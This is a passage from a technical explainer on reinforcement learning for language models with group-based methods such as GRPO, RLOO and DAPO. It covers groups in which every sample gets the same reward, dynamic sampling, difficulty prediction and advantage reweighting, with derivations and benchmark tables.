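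Safety training can run into the same problem. A model may answer a harmful request with eight refusals that all get reward 1, or with eight unsafe answers that all get the same lower reward. In either case, the group provides no learning signal. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), a model trained with GRPO learned nothing from 30 prompts and began to learn only with 1,000. Groups with equal rewards are a plausible reason, since a larger set is more likely to contain prompts with mixed results, but the paper does not report how many such groups there were.

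### How often groups agree

With rewards of 1 and 0, a group is unanimous if all $G$ completions are correct, which has probability $p^G$, or if all are incorrect, which has probability $(1-p)^G$:

$$P(\text{unanimous})=p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

| Group size | p = 0.5 | 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.01 or 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8% | 10% | 43% | 66% | 92% |
| 16 | under 0.1% | 1% | 19% | 44% | 85% |
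| 64 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 4% | 53% |

With groups of eight, all samples in most groups get the same reward when the success rate is below 8.3 percent or above 91.7 percent. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), which studies the effect of too much supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, derives this kind of threshold for any group size. It reports that 85 percent of groups had no gradient at the worst point of training.

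The share of groups in which every sample gets the same reward depends on how success rates vary across problems, not just on their average. If the model has a 50 percent chance of solving each problem, fewer than 1 percent of groups of eight have identical rewards. If it solves half the problems 99 percent of the time and the rest 1 percent of the time, the average is the same, but 92 percent of groups have identical rewards.

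Real training sets lie between these extremes. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Llama-3.1-8B's recorded success rates on Big-Math:

| Group size | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous groups | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

They also checked the result without the formula by drawing groups directly from the 64 recorded answers to each problem, which gave 43 percent for groups of eight. They say larger groups would not help with 11.2 percent of the problems, because the model failed all 64 attempts on 4.0 percent of problems and succeeded in all 64 on 7.2 percent. That figure is probably too high. If the model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 53 percent chance of failing all 64, but a large enough group would probably include a success.

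The Big-Math figures describe a fixed model, but the share of unanimous groups tends to grow during training. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of an ordinary GRPO run on MATH with groups of eight. Of 16,882 training steps, 58.8 percent produced unanimous groups, and the share rose from 53.6 percent early in the run to 61.0 percent in the middle and 61.8 percent late. *AAPO* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) plotted the proportion of zero advantages over training and found that it was more often near 100 percent in the later steps.

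*DAPO* (2025), which describes a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, shows a similar rise in the share of prompts that the model answers correctly every time. Bay and Yearick found that their formula reproduces the shape of this curve if the success rates on Big-Math improve steadily. But a generic curve that rises and levels off fits better, so the match is weak evidence for the details of their account.

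The set of prompts with unanimous groups can change even as their share rises. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) sorted prompts by how useful they were for training and found that many had moved into or out of the class with no training signal between steps 500 and 1,000. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from such training runs, recommends logging the share of unanimous groups from the first step, because learning can stop while the usual charts still look normal.

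### All correct and all wrong

An all-correct group and an all-wrong group have the same effect on the weights, but they call for different responses from a developer.

All-correct groups become more common as the model improves, and they mostly come from prompts it almost always answers correctly. At a success rate of 95 percent, about two thirds of groups of eight are all correct. The rest contain at least one error, and when there is exactly one, the incorrect completion gets a standardised advantage of −2.65. The model therefore continues to learn from its remaining mistakes, but finding each one requires generating many completions.

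All-wrong groups are a more serious problem than all-correct ones because they contain no correct completion to reinforce. If the model solves a prompt 1 percent of the time, about one in 13 groups of eight will be mixed. At 0.01 percent, about one in 1,250 will be, so a run that visits the prompt 15 times has only about a 1 percent chance of finding a correct completion. Until it finds one, training on that prompt can't raise the prompt's success rate, but training on other prompts can, because it changes the same weights.

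A prompt with no sampled success may still be solvable. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted the steps on which prompts of different difficulty produced mixed groups of eight. Prompts labeled "unlearnable" produced them on an average of 2.14 steps per run, compared with 3.13 for learnable prompts and 5.26 for easy ones. The model thus had fewer chances to learn from the unlearnable prompts, but it did have some, so a total lack of mixed groups cannot explain why it failed to learn them.

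One possible explanation is that the rare successes were poor examples. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes training models separately on easy, medium and hard problems, where hard meant the starting model had failed all eight attempts. The hard problems helped least, and easy and medium problems together worked better than the full set. The researchers also trained models on one problem at a time, using ten from each level. Some of the hard problems improved accuracy on other problems, but many reduced it sharply, sometimes below the starting model's.

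The rewarded completions suggest why. For one geometry problem, the model wrote the answer, 40, with no reasoning, and the checker accepted it. If that is the one success in a group of eight, it gets a standardised advantage of 2.65, so training strongly reinforces what may have been a guess. As long as every completion for such a prompt fails, the prompt wastes computation but does little harm.

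### Whether the zero is an error

When all eight completions in a group are correct, RLOO gives each an advantage of zero, even though the result suggests that the policy is doing well. RLOO's average update is correct partly because it includes these zeros, so they are not a flaw in the method.

Groups of two show this most simply. A pair is mixed with probability $2p(1-p)$. Its RLOO advantages are then 1 and −1, so its update is half the difference between the two log-probability gradients. On average that difference is $\nabla_\theta p/(p(1-p))$, as derived earlier. All other pairs contribute zero, so the average over all pairs is

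$$2p(1-p)\times\frac12\cdot\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{p(1-p)}=\nabla_\theta p.$$

The update from a mixed pair is larger than the true gradient by exactly the factor needed to make up for the zero updates from unanimous pairs. Adding a reward-based update from the unanimous pairs would move the average away from $\nabla_\theta p$, unless the added update averaged to zero.

The same balance holds for a single completion in a larger group. On a prompt with a success rate of 1 percent, a perfect critic would give every incorrect completion an advantage of −0.01. In a group of eight, RLOO gives an incorrect completion an advantage of zero 93 percent of the time, when the other seven are also wrong, and about −0.15 on average the rest of the time, so the overall average is also −0.01.

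*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) finds a bias that depends on a prompt's difficulty, but only among mixed groups. In the example, the mean reward of mixed groups is about 0.13, compared with a true success rate of 0.01, because every mixed group contains at least one success. The baseline is therefore much too high when only those groups are counted. Including the unanimous groups removes the bias from RLOO. GRPO's average update still differs from the plain policy gradient because GRPO divides by σ.

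Leaving the zeros out of the average would multiply the update for this prompt by about 13, compared with 1.01 for a prompt at 50 percent. Each prompt's expected direction would stay the same, but hard and easy prompts would count for more relative to medium ones. This matters for dynamic sampling, the part of DAPO that replaces unanimous groups with mixed ones.

### A smaller and noisier batch

Unanimous groups mainly waste computation. *DAPO* uses 512 prompts per batch and 16 completions per prompt, for a total of 8,192 completions. If half of the groups were unanimous, 4,096 completions would add nothing to the reward gradient but would take as long to generate as the others. In the run that Yu and colleagues examined, unanimous groups used more than 46 million tokens.

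Unanimous groups also make the batch gradient smaller. Suppose a batch has $B$ groups, of which $m$ are mixed, and the mixed groups are about equally informative and noisy. The algorithm adds up $m$ contributions and divides by $B$. The signal is proportional to $m/B$, while the noise is proportional to $\sqrt m/B$, because independent errors partly cancel. In Yu and colleagues' run, 41 percent of groups were mixed, so the signal would be 41 percent, and the noise 64 percent, of what a full batch of mixed groups would give.

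*DAPO* and *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) both describe the result as higher gradient variance. The absolute variance falls, because a group with identical rewards contributes no noise. The variance rises only relative to the square of the signal, by a factor of 2.4 in this example, so a developer would need 2.4 times as many prompts per batch to compensate.

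The optimiser partly compensates for the smaller gradient. Most developers train language models with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser. For each weight, AdamW divides a running average of the gradient by the typical size of recent gradients. If every gradient is half as large, both halve and the step stays the same. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) proves that multiplying all rewards by a constant therefore does not change the course of training, as long as the loss contains no KL or similar penalty.

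Unanimous groups, however, shrink the gradient's signal more than its noise. When a gradient is mostly noise, its typical size reflects the noise, so Adam's average progress depends on the ratio of signal to noise. In the example, that ratio is 64 percent of its value in a full batch, so Adam makes 64 percent of the full-batch progress per step, compared with 41 percent for plain gradient ascent. Adam makes up for much of the lost step size, but not for the information that the missing comparisons would have provided.

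The correction also takes time, because Adam's running averages must adjust to the smaller gradients. It is weaker if the software adds a large stabilising constant to Adam's denominator. Fontana and colleagues note that the usual value is $10^{-8}$ but that some reinforcement learning code uses $10^{-5}$, which can be comparable to a small gradient. If the loss includes a KL penalty, Adam rescales the penalty along with the reward gradient, so the penalty keeps its extra weight relative to the reward.

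A batch can change the model even when the rewards within every group are identical. Adam's running average still contains earlier gradients, so the weights keep moving in the previous direction for a while. Fontana and colleagues prove this for updates that clipping has cut to zero, and the same mechanism applies when the advantages are zero.

### Ties broken by minor rewards

Rewards of 1 and 0 produce many ties. *What Broke & Why* suggests using a reward with a range of values instead. If a programming task awards credit for each test passed, eight programs that all fail overall may still earn different rewards. Whether this helps depends on what these differences measure, because they determine the whole update in a group whose rewards would otherwise be identical.

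A length penalty shows how this can go wrong. *DAPO* gives a correct answer a reward of 1 and an incorrect one −1, then subtracts a penalty if the completion exceeds 16,384 tokens. The penalty grows steadily from 0 at that length to 1 at 20,480 tokens. Suppose seven of eight completions are correct and short enough to avoid the penalty. The table shows the advantage of the eighth completion in four cases:

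| Eighth completion | Reward | Mean-centred advantage | Standardised advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1 token over | 0.9998 | −0.0002 | −2.65 |
| Correct, 40 tokens over | 0.990 | −0.009 | −2.65 |
| Correct, 2,048 tokens over | 0.5 | −0.44 | −2.65 |
| Incorrect, no length penalty | −1 | −1.75 | −2.65 |

Dividing by σ makes one extra token count as much as a wrong answer, whereas without the division the advantage reflects the size of the difference. The *DAPO* recipe avoids this case because it discards any group in which every answer is correct, whatever the lengths. The case can still arise in a recipe that uses the penalty without that filter, or that discards only groups with exactly equal rewards.

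The effect follows from the definition of σ. Standardised advantages are zero when all the rewards in a group are equal, but without a small constant in the denominator, their mean square is exactly 1 whenever the rewards differ, however slightly. Xiong and colleagues argue that GRPO's advantages approach zero when the rewards in a group are nearly equal, which is true of mean-centred advantages but not of the standardised formula they analyse.

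The small constant in the denominator affects near ties, though not exact ones. A constant of 0.0001 would change the advantage for one extra token from −2.65 to −1.18. For 40 extra tokens the advantage would still be −2.57, so a constant of this size substantially shrinks the advantage only when the reward differences are tiny.

Minor rewards could have a large influence late in training, when the answers in most groups are either all correct or all wrong. If 59 percent of groups were like this before the length penalty, and the penalty produced different rewards within each of them, length would account for 59 percent of the batch's squared advantage. This may be acceptable when every answer is correct and the developer wants shorter ones, but when every answer is wrong, the penalty trains the model towards shorter wrong answers, much as the format reward in the earlier example favoured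 tidier ones.

Learned reward models carry a related risk. They give scores on a continuous scale, so the samples in a group rarely all get the same reward. Eight equally good answers will get slightly different scores, and dividing by σ turns those differences into a full-sized update even if they are only errors in the reward model.

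## Dynamic sampling and the choice of prompts with mixed results

The most direct remedy for unanimous groups is to throw them away and sample more prompts until the batch is full. *DAPO* calls this dynamic sampling. One training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts from the training set.
2. Sample $G$ completions for each prompt from the current policy.
3. Compare every completion's answer with the reference answer.
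4. Discard each group in which all completions are correct or all are incorrect, and put the other groups in a buffer.
5. If the buffer holds too few groups for a full training batch, return to step 1.
6. Compute the standardised advantages and update the policy.

The policy changes only in step 6, so the same weights generate every completion in the buffer, however many rounds it takes to fill. If only half of the groups are mixed, a training step needs about twice as many completions as it would without filtering.

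### Fewer steps, more completions

In early 2025, the DAPO developers trained Qwen2.5-32B, a pretrained model, on about 17,000 maths problems. They tested it on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school competition, and averaged its accuracy over 32 attempts per problem. They began with ordinary GRPO and added one change at a time:

| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
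| + ignoring completions cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + gradual length penalty | 41 |
| + averaging over all tokens | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 |

Dynamic sampling brought the largest single gain, 8 points, and took the model past the 47 percent that DeepSeek had reported for the same base model. But the changes are cumulative, so the table doesn't show what dynamic sampling would have added to plain GRPO. The gain also amounts to only 2.4 of 30 problems, and there is just one score per setting.

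Later tests of the whole recipe found much smaller gains over GRPO than the original 20 points. These tests used models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and averaged scores over several benchmarks. The gains were 0.3 to 1.1 points in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, 1.9 points in a test by Zhao and colleagues, and 0.9 and 3.8 points in *Learning from Hard Prompts* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026).

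According to *DAPO*, dynamic sampling hardly affects total training time and even shortens the time to convergence. One reason is that, in many systems, machines that finish early sit idle until the longest completions are done, and extra prompts can use that time. The other is that training needs fewer steps. The paper's main comparison, that DAPO beat DeepSeek's result with half the training steps, also counts policy updates. An update with dynamic sampling may take two or three times as many completions as one without it, so half the steps can require as much computation or more.

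Dynamic sampling takes more time and more completions for the same number of updates. Zhao and colleagues recorded an average of 212 seconds per step for DAPO and 122 for GRPO. Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026), in *Prompts Live on an Arc*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 300 updates with each method. GRPO took 19.8 hours and 0.61 million completions. Adding dynamic sampling raised this to 41.6 hours and 1.48 million completions, and raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 44.1 to 45.7 percent. Plain GRPO could have made about 720 updates with 1.48 million completions, so the final scores alone do not show which method makes better use of its samples.

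### Why replacing prompts keeps the average direction

Filtering leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, even though it removes most very hard and very easy prompts. This result comes from a derivation, not an experiment.

Write $\hat g_x$ for the update from one group on prompt $x$ and $P_{\text{mix}}(x)$ for the probability that the group is mixed. Unanimous groups give an update of zero, so

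$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g_x]=P_{\text{mix}}(x)\,\mathbb{E}[\hat g_x\mid\text{mixed}],\qquad\text{hence}\qquad \mathbb{E}[\hat g_x\mid\text{mixed}]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\hat g_x]}{P_{\text{mix}}(x)}.$$

Dynamic sampling keeps prompt $x$ with probability $P_{\text{mix}}(x)$. If $\bar P$ is the average of these probabilities over the training set, the average update from a kept group is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{P_{\text{mix}}(x)}{\bar P}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[\hat g_x]}{P_{\text{mix}}(x)}\right]=\frac{1}{\bar P}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbb{E}[\hat g_x]\big].$$

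The two factors of $P_{\text{mix}}(x)$ cancel, which leaves the ordinary average update divided by a number that is the same for every prompt.

Suppose 500 prompts have a success rate of 50 percent and 500 have a success rate of 1 percent, with groups of eight. About 496 of the easier prompts produce mixed groups, compared with about 39 of the harder ones. Each of those 39 groups gives, on average, 12.9 times the hard prompt's average update over all groups, including those that give zero. Since 39 times 12.9 is about 500, the hard prompts have the same influence as before filtering, although their groups make up only 7 percent of the batch.

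Okonkwo and colleagues state, as part of a corollary, that filtering after sampling only rescales GRPO's objective. The result also applies to RLOO. The derivation assumes that the current policy generated all the completions, that every kept group has equal weight, and that the discarded groups would have contributed nothing. DAPO meets the first assumption only approximately, because it makes 16 gradient updates on each batch and the policy has already changed by the second update.

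Dynamic sampling does change the scale and noise of the update. If 41 percent of groups are mixed, filling a batch with mixed groups takes 2.4 times as many prompts, and the average update is 2.4 times as large. Plain GRPO with 2.4 times as many prompts per batch would have the same number of mixed groups on average and add up the same gradients. It would then divide the sum by a larger number, but Adam mostly compensates for that. Dynamic sampling therefore works much like increasing the batch size as unanimous groups become more common. It also avoids computing gradients for unanimous groups, which contribute nothing to the update.

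Without comparing dynamic sampling to GRPO with a larger batch and the same total number of completions, it is hard to separate the benefit of filtering from that of less noisy updates. A training chart based only on filtered batches can also overstate how often the policy succeeds. At a success rate of 10 percent, for example, the average reward in mixed groups of eight is 17.6 percent.

### Resampling the same prompt

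An algorithm could instead stay with the same prompt and keep sampling until it has at least one correct and one incorrect completion. The expected number of completions is easy to calculate. The first is correct with probability $p$, and the algorithm then waits $1/(1-p)$ more completions on average for a failure. Otherwise it waits $1/p$ for a success. Altogether this gives

$$1+\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac{1-p}{p}=\frac{1}{p(1-p)}-1.$$

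Now suppose the algorithm trains on one correct and one incorrect completion from this sequence, with RLOO advantages of 1 and −1. Their average gradient difference is $\nabla_\theta p/(p(1-p))$, as shown earlier, so the average update is

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{p(1-p)}=\frac12\,\nabla_\theta\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This maximizes the log odds of success instead of the success rate. Every prompt now enters the batch exactly once, so nothing cancels the factor that enlarges updates from rare mixed groups.

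| Success rate | 50% | 25% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected completions | 3 | 4.3 | 10.1 | 20.1 | 100 |
| Weight relative to a 50% prompt | 1 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 25 |

The same figures apply to success rates of 75, 90, 95 and 99 percent, so the method needs as much sampling to find a rare failure as to find a rare success.

Redrawing whole groups has a similar effect. At a success rate of 1 percent, an algorithm needs an average of 12.9 groups of eight, or 104 completions, to get a mixed one. The prompt's average update is also 12.9 times as large as without resampling, because both numbers equal $1/P_{\text{mix}}(x)$ at any success rate. Resampling thus increases a hard prompt's influence in proportion to the computation spent on it, much as drawing that prompt more often would.

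### Rewards and penalties within mixed groups

Two papers from 2026 argue that group advantages become inaccurate on hard prompts once unanimous groups are excluded. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* describes a bias that makes the mean-centred advantage too low on average when the success rate is below one half, and too high when it is above. It also concludes that correct answers to hard prompts get too little credit.

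Gan and colleagues make a different complaint about dynamic sampling. They prove that restricting the average to mixed groups multiplies the expected advantages of correct and incorrect completions by

$$\alpha^+=\frac{1}{1-p^{G-1}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\alpha^-=\frac{1}{1-(1-p)^{G-1}}.$$

With a success rate of 10 percent and groups of eight, these factors are 1.00 for correct completions and 1.92 for incorrect ones. An incorrect completion has a 48 percent chance of being in an all-incorrect group, where its advantage is zero. Leaving out those zeros almost doubles the average penalty for the remaining incorrect completions. A correct completion is almost never in an all-correct group, so its average advantage hardly changes. Gan and colleagues conclude that the model learns to avoid the failures it has sampled and learns too little from its rare successes.

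The two claims are easier to compare with numbers. The table uses the same success rate and group size, and its last column removes the constant factor of 7/8 by which mean-centred advantages always fall short of RLOO's:

| Completion | Reward minus true success rate | Average mean-centred advantage in mixed groups | Average RLOO advantage in mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.900 | 0.788 | 0.900 |
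| Incorrect | −0.100 | −0.168 | −0.192 |

The shortfall for correct completions comes from this harmless constant, apart from an effect of one part in ten million. Under RLOO, $\alpha^+$ is never below 1, so the average credit for a correct answer in a mixed group isn't too low at any success rate. The penalties for incorrect answers are still larger, by exactly Gan and colleagues' factor of 1.92.

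Filtering makes the average penalty larger, but penalties do not dominate the update because the positive and negative advantages still sum to zero. At this success rate, 1,000 groups of eight contain 800 correct completions with an average mean-centred advantage of 0.788, for a total of 630. The 7,200 incorrect completions have an average advantage of −0.0875, for a total of −630. Filtering removes about 3,440 incorrect completions, all with an advantage of zero. The remaining 3,760 have an average advantage of −0.168, and their total is still −630.

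The totals have to match because the advantages in every group add up to zero. Filtering also leaves the advantages in each mixed group unchanged. Gan and colleagues' theorem is correct for averages per completion, but their conclusion about what the model learns does not follow from it. The conditional averages do affect an algorithm that resamples the same prompt until the results differ, but they change how much the prompt counts, not the direction of its average update.

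### Giving hard prompts more weight

Both papers propose remedies, and both report higher accuracy. A short calculation helps explain what the remedies do. Suppose a rule sets each completion's weight from its own correctness and the results of the others in its group. If correct completions get an average weight of $a$ and incorrect ones $-b$, the average update is

$$a\,\mathbb{E}[R\,s]-b\,\mathbb{E}[(1-R)\,s]=(a+b)\,\nabla_\theta p,$$

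because $\mathbb{E}[R\,s]=\nabla_\theta p$ and the two expectations add up to zero. Changing the balance between rewards and penalties therefore changes a prompt's total weight and the noise in its update, but the average still points towards a higher success rate on that prompt.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* proposes a remedy called History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW). HA-DW keeps a running estimate $C$ of the model's accuracy across batches and compares each group's success rate $\hat p$ with $C$. If $\hat p$ is below $C$, HA-DW multiplies the advantages of correct answers by $e^{|\hat p-C|}$ and those of incorrect answers by $e^{-|\hat p-C|}$. If $\hat p$ is above $C$, it swaps the two factors. It also scales all the weights by a constant.

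With $C=0.5$ and one correct completion out of eight, HA-DW changes the mean-centred advantages from 0.875 and −0.125 to 1.27 and −0.09, ignoring the constant. If the true success rate is also one in eight, the average update from such a group grows by 36 percent. By symmetry, the increase is the same for a prompt that the model solves seven times out of eight. HA-DW therefore raises the influence of both hard and easy prompts when their success rates are far from the model's average accuracy.

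The researchers added HA-DW to GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, another variant of GRPO. These are average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with HA-DW | DAPO | DAPO with HA-DW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.5 | 48.7 | 46.8 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.6 | 52.5 | 50.7 | 53.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 25.7 | 27.1 | 26.5 | 28.1 |

With GSPO, the gains were 0.9 to 2.1 points, and two programming benchmarks improved by 1.6 to 3.4 points on average. On MATH problems, the Qwen3-4B model trained with GRPO gained 3.4 points on the two hardest levels and little on the others. Most of the benefit remained without tracking the model's history. With $C$ fixed at 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6, that model's average accuracy was 47.8 to 48.1, compared with 48.7 with the running estimate.

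Gan and colleagues propose a simpler remedy, DA3PO, which keeps dynamic sampling and doubles the advantages of correct answers in any group where fewer than half the answers are correct. On a prompt whose groups nearly always fall below that threshold, this multiplies the average update by about $2-p$, or 1.9 at a success rate of $p = 0.1$. Easy prompts are almost unaffected. Plain GRPO gives very easy and very hard prompts the same extra weight, so DA3PO shifts the objective towards the hard ones.

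They trained two Qwen3 models for 200 steps with groups of 16 and averaged accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks. A factor of 1 is ordinary DAPO:

| Factor for correct answers on hard prompts | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.6 | 39.0 | 39.6 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.5 | 44.9 | 46.9 | 44.5 |

A gain of 5 points is large for such a small change. Some of it may come from selection, since Gan and colleagues reported each method's best checkpoint and chose the factor of 2 on the same benchmarks. But factors of 1.5 and 2.5 also beat DAPO, so the choice of factor can't explain the whole gain.

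Doubling only the weights on correct answers also effectively lowers the baseline. With two correct answers out of 16, the new weights match those from a larger step with a baseline of 0.067 instead of the group mean of 0.125. Low baselines made policies commit too early in the small experiments by Chung and colleagues, but that did not happen here. The average share of problems that the models solved at least once in 8 or 32 attempts rose from 55.9 to 62.1 percent for the smaller model and from 62.9 to 68.8 percent for the larger.

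The results are good evidence that extra weight on hard prompts helped in this setting, and weaker evidence that unbalanced penalties explain why. Doubling both rewards and penalties in the same groups would help to separate the effect of the extra weight from that of the imbalance, but Gan and colleagues varied only the factor on correct answers.

### Predicting difficulty before sampling

Dynamic sampling detects unanimous groups only after their responses have been generated and scored. An algorithm that predicted success rates well enough could avoid sampling most of these groups. However, this would change the objective, because a prompt that is never sampled contributes nothing, and larger updates from the remaining groups don't make up for the loss.

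DEPO, a method by Zhao and colleagues, uses a small language model, BERT, to estimate the difficulty of prompts. BERT is trained to predict the average reward of the policy's completions from the text of the prompt, using the groups that the policy generates anyway. For the first 100 steps, the estimator is trained but not used to select prompts. After that, DEPO samples only prompts with a predicted success rate between 20 and 80 percent.

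They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 1,000 steps with groups of eight. The accuracies are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.9 | 528 |
| GRPO with the estimator (DEPO) | 39.4 | 530 |
| DAPO | 39.8 | 905 |
| DAPO with the estimator instead of dynamic sampling | 40.3 | 530 |

The last two rows are the most useful comparison because only the method of choosing prompts differs. The estimator matched or slightly outperformed dynamic sampling with 41 percent fewer GPU hours. There is no run that uses DAPO's other changes without filtering prompts, so it is unclear how much choosing prompts helps within that recipe.

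For a 7-billion-parameter model, DEPO's gain over GRPO varied with the training data. It was only 0.3 points on the DAPO problems, many of which were already suitably difficult for the model, compared with 0.8 on an easier collection and 1.5 on a harder one. To learn well, the estimator also needs training on more than average rewards. It learns to predict how unlikely the question's text is under the policy and to rank prompts by difficulty. Without the text-prediction task, the small model's accuracy fell to 38.0, almost the same as GRPO's.

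Once training stabilized, DEPO rejected about 41 percent of candidate prompts. Some of them would have produced mixed groups. For example, an accurate estimator would exclude a prompt with a 10 percent success rate, even though it produces a mixed group of eight 57 percent of the time. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the range is a rule of thumb and that overly aggressive filtering reduced accuracy. The policy's average training reward also jumped when filtering began, but excluding the hardest prompts would raise that average even if the policy had not improved, so the benchmark scores are better evidence of improvement.

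Okonkwo and colleagues predict difficulty from each prompt's own history. Their method, ARCUS, stores an estimate of each prompt's success rate and the uncertainty of that estimate. It uses the arcsine scale, on which sampling noise is roughly the same at every success rate. Each new group updates the estimate, and even an all-wrong group is informative because it shows that the success rate is probably low. ARCUS also shifts all the estimates over time to allow for the policy's improvement, since a prompt that looked moderately difficult when the policy last attempted it may since have become easy. Two other history-based methods lacked this correction and drifted towards prompts with true success rates of 75 to 80 percent.

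ARCUS then favours prompts that are likely to give mixed groups and whose success rates are near a target. The target starts at 50 percent and moves towards harder prompts as long as the predicted share of mixed groups stays within 3 percentage points of the best available. The target settled near 43 percent with groups of four, 29 percent with groups of eight and 18 percent with groups of 16, since larger groups are more likely to contain a rare success. ARCUS samples 25 percent more prompts than it needs and discards most of the unanimous groups.

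The table compares methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B after 300 updates. KGPS is the strongest of the other history-based methods that Okonkwo and colleagues tested:

| Method | Completions (millions) | Mixed share of generated groups | Hours | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.61 | 47% | 19.8 | 44.1 |
| Dynamic sampling | 1.48 | 41% | 41.6 | 45.7 |
| KGPS | 0.61 | 75% | 20.0 | 45.7 |
| ARCUS without extra prompts | 0.61 | 81% | 20.0 | 46.2 |
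| ARCUS | 0.77 | 79% | 24.1 | 46.9 |

KGPS matched dynamic sampling's accuracy with 59 percent fewer completions. ARCUS did better than both, and needed only 0.45 million completions to match dynamic sampling's final accuracy. When Okonkwo and colleagues kept the target at 50 percent, accuracy fell from 46.9 to 46.3, so most of the gain over GRPO doesn't depend on moving towards harder prompts. Accuracy fell more, by about a point, when they ignored the predicted chance of a mixed group.

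These results need replication. Each method's gain over GRPO varied by no more than 0.1 points across three models. Single training runs on these benchmarks often differ by a point or more, so the gains are remarkably steady, even for the three-run averages that Okonkwo and colleagues report. Zhao and colleagues' measurements provide some independent support for the broader finding that predicting difficulty can save a large share of the completions.

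### Trying failed theorems again

Replacing a prompt makes less sense when hard prompts are the main reason for training. *GDEPO* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses theorem proving, where the model writes a complete proof in the formal language Lean and a program checks it. When every proof in a group fails, the method samples another group for the same theorem. It stops at the first group with a valid proof or at a fixed limit (the paper gives three as an example). It does not resample groups in which every proof is correct.

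With groups of eight and a success rate of 1 percent, allowing up to three extra rounds raises the chance of finding a valid proof from 8 to 27 percent and the expected number of completions from 8 to 28. The theorem's average influence on training rises by the same factor, about 3.6. GDEPO increases this influence further by taking several additional update steps on groups that succeeded only after resampling. These steps require no new completions.

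Yan and colleagues also changed the advantage, because they wanted proofs to be short and free of repetition as well as correct. Their three rewards, for correctness, brevity and lack of repetition, each range from −1 to 1 and have equal weight. A long, repetitive but valid proof can therefore score close to −1 in total, while a short invalid one scores close to 1, and GRPO would give the higher advantage to the invalid proof. In GDEPO, correctness alone determines the sign of the advantage for theorems with a low success rate, and the other rewards affect only its size. This rule can also give non-zero advantages to groups in which every proof fails.

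In one experiment, researchers further trained Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a theorem prover, on 30,000 theorems. A much larger model had failed to prove 30 percent of them in 32 attempts each.

| Benchmark | Before training | After GDEPO |
|---|---|---|
| MiniF2F (244 problems) | 84.6% | 86.2% |
| MathOlympiadBench (360 problems) | 60 solved | 65 solved |
| PutnamBench (644 problems) | 25 solved | 46 solved |

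The table shows a striking improvement on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, but it compares a model before and after additional training, and ordinary GRPO on the same theorems might have produced part of the gain. Yan and colleagues also compared GDEPO with GRPO on training sets with 10 to 50 percent hard theorems. GDEPO performed better each time, and its lead grew with the share of hard theorems, as expected if the extra attempts help. But GDEPO also generates more proofs and takes more update steps, so the comparison does not show that resampling is a better use of computation than attempting other theorems.

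## Learning from groups in which all samples agree

Dynamic sampling discards unanimous groups, although generating them has already taken time. Several other methods train on these groups instead. Because all the rewards in such a group are equal, these methods must use information beyond those rewards to determine whether to make its completions more or less likely. Researchers have used earlier attempts at the same prompt, results on other prompts, a reference model or answer, and the policy's uncertainty about individual tokens.

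RLOO's update is already correct on average with the zeros included, so none of this information repairs a bias in it. The information can reduce noise, or it can change what training maximises. To tell these apart, suppose an algorithm gives every completion a weight of $c$ in an all-correct group and $-d$ in an all-wrong one. The average log-probability gradient is $\nabla_\theta p/p$ among correct completions and $-\nabla_\theta p/(1-p)$ among incorrect ones, so unanimous groups add

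$$p^G c\,\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{p}+(1-p)^G d\,\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{1-p}=\big[c\,p^{G-1}+d\,(1-p)^{G-1}\big]\nabla_\theta p$$

to the average update. Even crude rewards and penalties therefore keep the average direction on a single prompt. They mainly give more weight to very easy and very hard prompts. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* favours hard prompts on purpose, including those with no observed success, and reports that this helps most in training from scratch. The calculation fails if $c$ and $d$ depend on the wording of the completions.

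### Remembering earlier attempts

Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, replace the group with a stored estimate of each prompt's success rate, $\hat v$. Their method, SPO, works as follows:

1. Before training, sample eight completions for every prompt and store the share of correct ones as the first $\hat v$.
2. At each step, draw a batch of prompts, favouring those with $\hat v$ near one half.
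3. Sample one completion per prompt and give it a reward of 1 or 0.
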